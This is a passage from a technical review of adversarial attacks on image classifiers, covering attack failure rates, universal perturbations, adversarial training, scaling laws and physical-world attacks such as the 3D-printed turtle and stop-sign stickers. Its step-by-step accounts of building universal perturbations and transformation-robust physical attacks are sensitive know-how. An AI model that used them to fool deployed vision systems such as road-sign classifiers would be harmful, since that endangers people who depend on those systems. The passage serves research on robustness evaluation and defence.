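Ordinarily trained convolutional networks fail on practically every image when attacked at the usual perturbation limit. The last of the 99 entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard is an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, a wide CNN with 28 layers. It labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% when AutoAttack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Ranked only by accuracy on unaltered images, it would be third.

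The result also holds for other attacks and larger pictures. The basic iterative method alone cut the accuracy of the ResNet-56 tested by Dong and colleagues from 92.6% to 0.0% at the same budget. On ImageNet, the Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on every picture at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

### How small a change is enough

The median smallest change needed to fool the ResNet-56 was 0.002, or about half of one step on the 255-step pixel scale. Its robustness curve therefore starts at 92.6%, falls by roughly half by 0.002 and reaches zero no later than the standard budget of 8/255, or 0.031. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so if an attacker has to save the picture, the smallest possible ℓ∞ change is a full step, 1/255.

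The ℓ2 results look different for small and large pictures until one allows for the number of pixels. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump had found adversarial images at a median distance of 0.13 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet and 0.84 on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the typical change per value:

$$\frac{0.13}{\sqrt{3{,}072}} \approx 0.0023, \qquad \frac{0.84}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0022.$$

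Both are a little over half a step. HopSkipJump can miss closer images, so the true distances may be smaller still.

### One pattern for most images

All of these attacks compute a new change for each picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that would change a network's label on most pictures it was added to.

Such a pattern is easy to find for a linear classifier. A sign step of 0.1 lowers the linear three-pixel score by 0.35 for any image (unless a pixel value hits the end of its range), so it flips the classification of every image that scores between 0 and 0.35. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, so it was not obvious that one direction would work for most of them.

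Their algorithm builds the pattern $v$ from many small DeepFool runs:

1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Add $v$ to the next training picture $x_i$. If the label already differs from the network's label for $x_i$ alone, go on to the next picture.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest further change $\Delta v_i$ that takes $x_i + v$ across the boundary.
4. Replace $v$ with $v + \Delta v_i$, and project the result back into the budget if it has grown too large.
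5. Go through the pictures again until the pattern changes the labels of a chosen share of them.

A change that helps with one picture can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm usually needs several passes. It is designed to find any universal pattern that fits the budget, not the smallest one.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, about ten per class, and tested them on the 50,000 validation pictures. The ℓ∞ budget was 10/255. The ℓ2 budget was 2,000 on the 0–255 pixel scale (7.8 on the 0–1 scale), which is about 4% of the ℓ2 norm of an average picture and roughly nine times the median that HopSkipJump needed when it altered each picture separately. The table gives the share of validation pictures whose predicted label changed. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates when the ℓ∞ pattern made for one network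 was tried on the other five.

| Network | Own pattern, ℓ2 | Own pattern, ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ pattern on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

The patterns transferred best between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. But the VGG-19 pattern changed more than half the labels on every other network in the table, even though it was computed without querying any of them. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a survey of later methods, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) regard such patterns as more practical than image-specific changes because the attack itself needs little computation.

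The rates in this table count every changed label, including labels that were already wrong, whereas attack success rates count only pictures the network first classified correctly. Suppose a network has 70% clean accuracy and a pattern changes 80% of its labels. At most 30 of those 80 percentage points can come from pictures the network already misclassified, so at least 50 must come from the 70% it classified correctly. The attack success rate could therefore be anything from 71% to 100%.

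Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the pattern pushed most of GoogLeNet's classes towards a few dominant labels. The changed ImageNet labels therefore don't seem to be mainly confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. The researchers hypothesize that the dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

The attacker needs few pictures. With 500, fewer than one per class, the algorithm produced a pattern that changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new pictures. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes two later methods that need fewer or none. One derives the pattern from the Jacobian matrices of a network's feature maps using a small number of pictures, and the other, fast-feature-fool, uses no data. A network also has more than one such pattern. Shuffling the training pictures gave five patterns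 for GoogLeNet that pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which helps explain why training on known patterns did little for VGG-F. After five extra rounds of training with ten known patterns, a newly computed one still changed 76.2% of VGG-F's labels, down from 93.7%.

### Why published rates disagree

Some papers report much lower failure rates for similar networks. A gap between two rates can come from differences in the data, the network, its clean accuracy, or whether the rate counts all pictures, only those initially correct, or all changed labels. It can also come from the norm, the budget and the pixel scale on which the budget is stated, or from the attack's loss, number of steps and step size. A reader needs all of these details to compare two rates.

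Older failure rates often differ because the attacks differed. Goodfellow and colleagues reported a 99% error rate in 2014 using a single FGSM step, but one step was enough only because their classifier was linear. For a CNN, a single-step rate is only a lower limit on how often the network can fail. The modest success rates of the one-pixel attack in 2017 reflect a tight ℓ0 budget rather than unusually robust networks.

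The low failure rates in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Luján-Mora, 2024) are harder to explain. VGG-16's accuracy fell by an average of 25% under FGSM and PGD and 35% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Yet a universal pattern of 10/255 changed 78% of VGG-16's labels on ImageNet, and the Square Attack's random opening stripes fooled the same architecture on at least half of the pictures. A white-box attack that computes a separate change for each picture should fool the network more often than either.

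The budgets were 0.3 for FGSM and 0.1 for PGD, but it is unclear how large these were, because the paper says only that the pixel values were normalised to "a particular range". On a scale from 0 to 1, they would be large, at about 77 and 26 pixel steps. But some versions of VGG16 take values on a scale from 0 to 255, on which 0.3 would be less than a third of one step.

The PGD settings raise a second problem. The attack started from the original picture and took 40 steps of size 0.001, so it could change a pixel value by at most 0.04, well short of its budget of 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 10/255, which should still have been enough to make an ordinary network misclassify almost every picture. However, the written description says that each step added a fraction of the gradient, not of its sign. If the code did the same, the picture would hardly have changed, because gradient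 entries are usually much smaller than 1.

The study's results are also inconsistent. In the detailed figures, accuracy falls from 82% to 65% under FGSM and to 68% under PGD. These are drops of 17 and 14 points, or 21% and 17% of the starting accuracy, and none of these figures matches the 25% in the abstract. The abstract also calls the Carlini-Wagner attack less effective but reports the largest drop for it. The study is not good evidence that VGG16 withstands attacks within these budgets, because it is more likely that the attacks were weak or faulty.

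Podder and Ghosh report much higher failure rates, but their six attacks had very different amounts of room. The network in their main comparison, on MNIST, has no convolutional layers despite the paper's title, only a layer of 128 units between the pixels and the ten outputs. They state a budget only for FGSM, 0.1. They do, however, give each attack's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of image quality. For pixel values from 0 to 1, this is

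$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{mean squared change}),$$

so a reader can work backwards to the typical change. FGSM's PSNR of 22.5 gives $\sqrt{10^{-2.25}} = 0.075$, which is consistent with its budget of 0.1.

| Attack | Accuracy after the attack | Typical change per pixel, from the PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10% | 0.075 |
| Basic iterative method | 2% | 0.075 |
| JSMA | 7.5% | 0.066 |
| PGD | 1.35% | 0.21 |
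| DeepFool | 0.98% | 0.74 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.7% | 0.21 |

The first two rows allow a fair comparison between one step and many, because both attacks changed the images by the same amount. The iterated attack left a fifth as many digits correctly classified. PGD looks slightly stronger still, but its typical change of 0.21 is too large for a budget of 0.1, so its actual limit was at least twice as high. DeepFool is supposed to find the smallest harmful change, yet here it altered the average pixel by about three quarters of the full range, which leaves little of the original digit. The Carlini-Wagner row makes no sense as a result about the network, because the images changed as much as PGD's but accuracy stayed around the level one would expect with no attack.

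Podder and Ghosh tested a CNN with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.1 was 12%. They don't report its accuracy on clean images, so the attack's success rate can't be calculated. The network was small and trained for only five rounds, so it may have misclassified many images even without the attack. They also say that a different optimiser and other settings raised the 12% to 18.7%, but the new settings apparently included a smaller budget of 0.01, which could easily account for the improvement. Their tests of the number of units and of the number of classes list the same five pairs of loss and accuracy, which suggests a copying error.

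Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, do report clean accuracy, which makes their results easier to check. They tested four CNNs and one network without convolutions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Subtracting their published drops from the clean accuracies gives these figures for the CNNs on MNIST:

| Network | Clean | After FGSM | After PGD | After DeepFool |
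|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 91% | 80% | 90% | about 0% |
| Simple CNN | 96% | 12% | 10% | 24% |
| MobileNetV2 | 96% | 88% | 93% | 0% |
| VGG11 | 96% | 92% | 81% | 3% |

(LeNet's published drop under DeepFool is 93 points, which is more than its clean accuracy, so at least one of the two figures must be slightly wrong.)

Zarras et al. attribute the differences to architecture. For example, they say LeNet suffered little damage under PGD because its convolutional and pooling layers reduce noise. But those layers didn't help at all against DeepFool. DeepFool has no fixed budget, so its success doesn't prove that adversarial examples existed within PGD's budget. The comparison with FGSM is more worrying, because PGD did less damage than FGSM in four of the twelve combinations of CNN and dataset, including LeNet on MNIST. Either PGD had a smaller budget or its settings were poor. In both cases,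 the ranking of the networks depends on the attack as well as on their design. Both this study and Podder and Ghosh's took their attacks from ART, the library whose Auto-PGD did badly in AttackBench, though that doesn't show that its other attacks are faulty.

Clean accuracy also explains why MobileNetV2 appeared more robust than the simple CNN on CIFAR-10. FGSM lowered the simple CNN's accuracy by 43 points and MobileNetV2's by only 3. But the simple CNN started at 61%, while MobileNetV2 started at 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, so MobileNetV2 had little accuracy to lose. On Fashion-MNIST, where MobileNetV2 started at 84%, PGD lowered its accuracy by 75 points.

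## How far does adversarial training lower the failure rate?

Adversarial training, the one empirical defence that has remained effective under re-testing, lowers the failure rate a lot but does not bring it close to zero. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench fails on about 26% of images under attack, compared with 100% for the ordinarily trained one.

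### Training on the attack's own images

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each image within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images. For each batch of images, the training program runs an attack against the current weights, computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and updates the weights to lower that loss. Each update changes the network, so the program has to compute a new attack for the next batch.

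For the linear three-pixel classifier, the sign step gives the inner maximum exactly. At a budget of 0.1, it raises the loss from 0.55 to 0.72. Adversarial training adjusts the weights to reduce the 0.72 rather than the 0.55 used in ordinary training. The weights can change to raise the score or to shrink the sum of their absolute values, which determines how far the attack can lower the score.

No single step gives the exact maximum for a CNN, so the program approximates it with PGD, which takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this computation in forward passes. An ordinary training step takes about three, because the backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Their adversarial step takes 27. Ten steps of PGD take 20 of these, computing the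 logits of the unaltered image takes 1, and the loss and weight update take the other 6.

Training with a single-step attack takes much less computation than training with a multi-step one, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, where the network resists the single-step attack but is still easily fooled by attacks with several steps. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares single-step training with ten-step PGD training on a small CNN. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 22.7% with the single-step method and 23.8% with PGD. At 32/255, it was 0.0% and 4.1%, respectively.

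The training loss developed under the name TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A larger $\beta$ favours robustness over clean accuracy. On RobustBench, TRADES has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, while the original method by Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% and 44.04% with the same architecture.

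Part of that gap may simply come from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Leslie Rice and colleagues reported this in 2020 and found that stopping near the peak recovered most of the benefit claimed for newer training methods. Their network, trained with PGD and stopped early, has 53.42% robust accuracy on RobustBench. That is slightly more than the TRADES network, but theirs is also twice as wide.

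### More images and larger networks

Most of the later progress on CIFAR-10 came from more training images and larger networks. These entries, all tested at 8/255, mark the main steps in the version of RobustBench from April 2026:

| Year | Training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CIFAR-10 only | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | extra unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
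| 2020 | extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width. Developers label unlabelled photographs with an ordinary classifier before using them. RobustBench does not count the synthetic images as extra data because they come from image generators trained on CIFAR-10.

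The attack success rate fell from 49% for the first network in the table to 21% for the last. Some entries show the effects of data and network size separately. The 2020 method reached 57.14% with a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 alone, so extra photographs added almost nine points. Trained with a 2021 method on 100 million synthetic images, a ResNet-18 scored 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 scored 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 scored 66.10%.

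The leaderboard had no entries from after 2024. Wang reports a higher figure, 76.4%, after replacing the 2024 network's final layer with his distance-based classifier. The unmodified network scored 74.1% in the same test, but the change lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang used only a quarter of the test images and an attack of his own design, so his result needs an independent adaptive test before it counts as a record.

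Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. RobustBench's top CIFAR-100 entry has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. It uses the same method, architecture and number of synthetic images as the CIFAR-10 network with 70.69% robust accuracy. Lower clean accuracy explains only about half of the difference. The attack succeeded on 24% of the images that the CIFAR-10 network initially classified correctly, compared with 43% for the CIFAR-100 network. If the attack had succeeded on only 24% for CIFAR-100 too, robust accuracy there would have been 57%.

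CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so its training set has 500 images per class instead of 5,000. The classes are also more similar to one another, and an attacker can succeed with any of 99 wrong labels instead of nine.

### A scaling law and its ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computation would eventually solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from seven generator settings. Their main formula for the loss is

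$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E(1+F)^{\epsilon},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when synthetic images resemble real ones more closely. The remaining symbols are constants fitted to the results. ($\beta$ and $\epsilon$ are exponents here, unrelated to the TRADES weight and the perturbation budget.) $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images, so it combines clean and adversarial performance.

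The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third depends on neither, and only better images can reduce it. The fitted formula also predicted the losses for two generator settings that the researchers had left out of the fit.

It found that the best network size grows roughly as the 0.48 power of the amount of computation, and the best number of training images as the 0.52 power. With ten times as much computation, the network should therefore be three times as large and be trained on slightly more than three times as many images. By this rule, the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. It had 267 million weights and scored 70.69%, while a network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%. The network that scored 73.71% was trained with more computation,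 on 500 million images including repeats.

The long-range forecast is that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The record network used a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

This forecast is uncertain because it extends almost a billionfold beyond the data and depends on the formula chosen. For one of the better generators, the lowest possible loss under the formula is 0.56, but the researchers' simplest fit, which has no minimum, predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations. The study also covers only one family of CNNs and one training method, so the ceiling may not apply to a different approach.

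Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people could do better. AutoAttack had left 2,629 of the 10,000 test images misclassified by their best network, including about 630 that the network got wrong before any attack. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of these images and then the originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

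Some altered images no longer showed their original class. The team called an image valid if at least two of four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Removing the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

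An attack within the usual budget of 8/255 can therefore change the correct label of an image, at least when it targets a robust network. Some of the failures on the leaderboard are thus not the network's mistakes. The exact share is uncertain because the three researchers who judged the tiny pictures are a small and unrepresentative sample. Their accuracy may also match the forecast partly by coincidence, since the two numbers measure different things.

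### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network would achieve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the difference for 186 networks from RobustBench. The last two columns give the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, first against the best ordinary network of any kind and then against an ordinary network of the same architecture. The number in brackets is how many networks had an exact match.

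| Test | Average clean accuracy | Loss against the best | Loss against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 (30) |

The last column is the fairer estimate of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have different designs. It could still understate the drop, because many of the robust networks trained on millions of additional images and their ordinary counterparts did not. The averages also include many old networks. One WideResNet-28-10 trained with 10 million synthetic images has 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the same leaderboard.

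Researchers disagree about whether some loss of clean accuracy is inevitable. In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case where it is. In their artificial dataset, one feature matches the label, say, 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot reverse it. Many other features are each only weakly related to the label but together predict it almost perfectly. The attacker can make all of these weak features point to the wrong label by changing each one slightly. A classifier can exceed 95% clean accuracy only by using the weak features, which makes it vulnerable. In this dataset, any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

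Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that images of different classes in real collections are usually more than twice the standard budget apart. A classifier could then give every altered image the label of the nearest original and be both accurate and robust on that collection. This shows that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not built into the images, but it does not provide a way to learn such a classifier from a limited training set. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found complicate the argument, because an altered image can be closest to a picture of a horse and still look like something else to people.

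The leaderboard is more consistent with a practical difficulty in achieving both clean and robust accuracy than with a fixed trade-off between them. Between 2018 and 2024, clean and robust accuracy rose together. MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of a robust network and an accurate ordinary one, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is almost eight points higher than the top entry's and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower, though MixedNUTS also used extra data.

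Developers still have to choose how much weight to give clean and robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks training methods by the unweighted average of the two. On a small CIFAR-10 network, one method had 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy, and another had 81.90% and 49.40%. Their averages are almost identical, but a user more worried about attacks than about everyday mistakes would prefer the first.

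### Are transformers more robust than CNNs?

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. Some of the most robust ImageNet classifiers are transformers, as this table shows. It comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which compares four robust networks with human judgements. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, on 1,000 images.

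| Network | Type | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The table does not show whether transformers do better than CNNs. A transformer comes first, but ConvNeXt, a modernised CNN, beats the other transformer by more than ten points. The models also vary in size by a factor of four, and ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with weaker data augmentation (random changes to the training images that add variety). Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are the closest match, and they differ by only 2.2 points.

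Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) offer a better comparison in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* because they trained CNNs and transformers of similar size with the same recipe. They also included two networks from a 2021 study by Yutong Bai and colleagues, who had concluded that CNNs and transformers are about equally robust when their size and training match. All the networks in the next table were trained against ℓ∞ attacks only, so the last two columns show robustness to kinds of change that the networks had not encountered in training.

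| Network | Type | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Bai) | CNN | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| ViT-S (Bai) | transformer | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | CNN | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | transformer | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | CNN | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | transformer | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

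Under the ℓ∞ norm, CNNs and transformers differ by less than two points in each pair, and the CNN is ahead in both newer pairs. Changes in training made a much larger difference. Singh and colleagues started from a network already trained to classify unaltered images, added heavy augmentation and extended adversarial training from 50 to 300 passes through the data. These changes raised the small ViT in the table from 34.4% to 48.1% and the small ConvNeXt from 37.6% to 49.5%. A transformer trained with a good method could therefore easily beat a CNN trained with an older one, even if its design is no more robust.

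Transformers seem to have an advantage under the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, particularly over ResNets, but a small architectural change closes much of that gap. The first layer of a standard ViT or ConvNeXt cuts the image into separate patches. A convolutional stem replaces that layer with several small overlapping filters. In the basic training setup, this change hardly affected ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ robustness, but it raised its ℓ2 robustness from 28.9% to 40.2% and its ℓ1 robustness from 8.8% to 18.6%. Singh and colleagues could not explain why the effect was so large. The best transformers in their comparison also have a convolutional stem, so they are not purely attention-based.

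### Larger budgets and other norms

An adversarially trained classifier's accuracy falls gradually as the attack budget rises past the one used in training. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B at 4/255 and measured its accuracy as 75.9% without an attack, 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Further training at 8/255 raised accuracy at that budget to 33.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 71.7%.

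Robustness under another norm is harder to predict. With an ℓ1 budget of 75, the tester can change 75 of an ImageNet picture's 150,528 values across their full range, whereas ℓ∞ training only prepares the network for small changes to every value. In the three-pixel classifier, improving robustness under one norm can reduce it under another. Changing the classifier's score to $2.5a - 0.95$ still gives the original image a score of 0.3. The sum of the absolute weights falls from 3.5 to 2.5, so the smallest harmful ℓ∞ change grows from 0.086 to 0.12. But the largest weight rises from 2 to 2.5, so the smallest harmful ℓ1 change, which alters only the pixel with that weight, shrinks from 0.15 to 0.12.

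In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tried to measure this effect with an automated testing tool. On ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst norm than under ℓ∞, and the four networks he shows in detail were all weakest under ℓ1. The direction agrees with Singh and colleagues' results, but the size of the gap is unreliable. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the difference between average and worst-case robustness, but the results section gives 11.2 for that difference. For three of the ten networks, the paper also lists robust accuracies that belong to other entries on the leaderboard. Even a careful measurement would depend on the budgets chosen, because no ℓ1 budget is naturally equivalent to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

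Developers can train against several norms at once. According to Singh and colleagues, this makes a classifier less robust under each norm than training for that norm alone.

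## Do the failures persist when the altered image is printed and photographed?

Many of the failures persist, and far more do if the attacker allows for the camera when computing the change. In nearly all the experiments described so far, the tester supplied the exact pixel values that the network received. Printing and photographing an image alters those values, because the printer can't reproduce every colour and the camera can lose small differences. Moving the camera also changes the object's apparent size and angle, and the attacker usually has no control over the lighting or the background.

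The three-pixel classifier shows how distance can undo an attack. Close up, the altered image (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) scores −0.05 and gets the wrong label. Suppose that from further away the camera can't separate the first two pixels and records their average for both. The image becomes (0.45, 0.45, 0.5), which scores 0.10 and gets the correct label. Averaging cancels the attack because the attack lowered $a$ and raised $b$ by the same amount.

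### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2016. They printed ordinary and altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and classified the cropped pictures with Inception v3. QR codes in the corners of each page let a program straighten and crop the photographs. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen pictures.

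They also defined a destruction rate. Among pictures that the network got right before the attack and wrong after it, this is the share that the network gets right again once the altered pictures are printed and photographed.

| Attack and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method, 16/255 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
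| Least likely class, 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Basic iterative method, 4/255 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% |
| Least likely class, 4/255 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

At 16/255, the attack that was most effective on the files was least effective on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. In separate simulations, blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterated attacks' successes, while changes in brightness and contrast had little effect. Selecting only images that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence before printing did not improve survival, and the destruction rate for the basic iterative method at 16/255 rose from 40.4% to 60.0%.

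The phone pointed roughly straight at the page under normal indoor light, so the test covered only mild distortions. But Kurakin and colleagues had done nothing to help the changes survive, and an attacker who tried could expect to do better. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six pictures and budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Ordinary FGSM and PGD changes did not survive printing this time. When the attack computed its loss from the network's predictions after printing and photography, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Six pictures are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but the result suggests that even a faint pattern can survive if the attacker accounts for printing and photography.

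### Averaging over random transformations

The usual way to make a change survive is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced and which testers also use against randomised defences. The attacker can't know the exact distance, angle and lighting of the eventual photograph, so the attack looks for a change that works on average over many plausible ones:

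$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\log p_t\big(T(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(T(x'),\, T(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $T$ is a random transformation drawn from the chosen range $\mathcal{T}$, and $p_t$ is the probability of the target label. The second term penalises visible differences. Athalye and colleagues measured $d$ in a colour space where colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people.

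For a three-dimensional object, $x$ is the texture, the pattern of colours on its surface, and each transformation produces a picture of the object from one viewpoint. One pass of the algorithm works like this:

1. The program assembles 40 random views, varying the camera distance, rotation, background, lighting, printed colours and camera noise. At least eight are new, and it may reuse the rest from the previous pass to save computation.
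2. It renders the object with the current texture in each view and classifies the 40 pictures.
3. It averages the objective over the pictures and computes the gradient with respect to the texture. In a fixed view, each pixel is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so the chain rule can continue from the network's input back to the texture.
4. It moves the texture a small step along the gradient and clips any invalid colours.

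The same averaging repairs the three-pixel attack. This example averages over one close photograph and three distant ones, using the ordinary loss without the penalty. The gradient is (−0.85, +0.43, −0.21) for the close photograph and (−0.23, −0.23, −0.23) for each distant one, so the average is (−0.39, −0.07, −0.23). The attack should now lower $b$ instead of raising it. A sign step of 0.21 gives (0.29, 0.19, 0.39), which scores −0.015 close up and −0.165 from a distance. A step of this size with the original signs would still fail from a distance.

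The change must be larger to work reliably. The smallest ℓ∞ change that works at both distances is 0.133, compared with 0.086 for the close view alone. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that perturbations generally had to be larger to work across a wider range of transformations.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" first tests expectation over transformation (EOT) in simulation, on 1,000 flat pictures and on 200 textures for ten virtual objects. It then tests two 3D-printed objects, a turtle meant to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball meant to be classified as "espresso". Inception v3 classified photographs of each object taken from 100 viewpoints.

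| Test | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pictures, simulated views | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Virtual objects, simulated views | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network classified the same two objects correctly in every photograph when they had their normal colours. Many of the other wrong labels were similar to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle. Two objects are too few to establish a general success rate, and the attackers had full access to the network, but the turtle shows that ordinary changes of viewpoint don't always restore the correct label.

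### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes a stop-sign attack that averages over real photographs of the sign as well as simulated changes to them. Real photographs can include physical effects that a simulation leaves out. A mask confines the changes to chosen areas of the sign, and an extra term in the loss penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The attacker prints the pattern, cuts it out and sticks it on the sign.

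Their main target, LISA-CNN, was a very small network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It distinguished 17 American road signs with 91% accuracy on unaltered images. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) used the same architecture with images of only 32 × 32 pixels.

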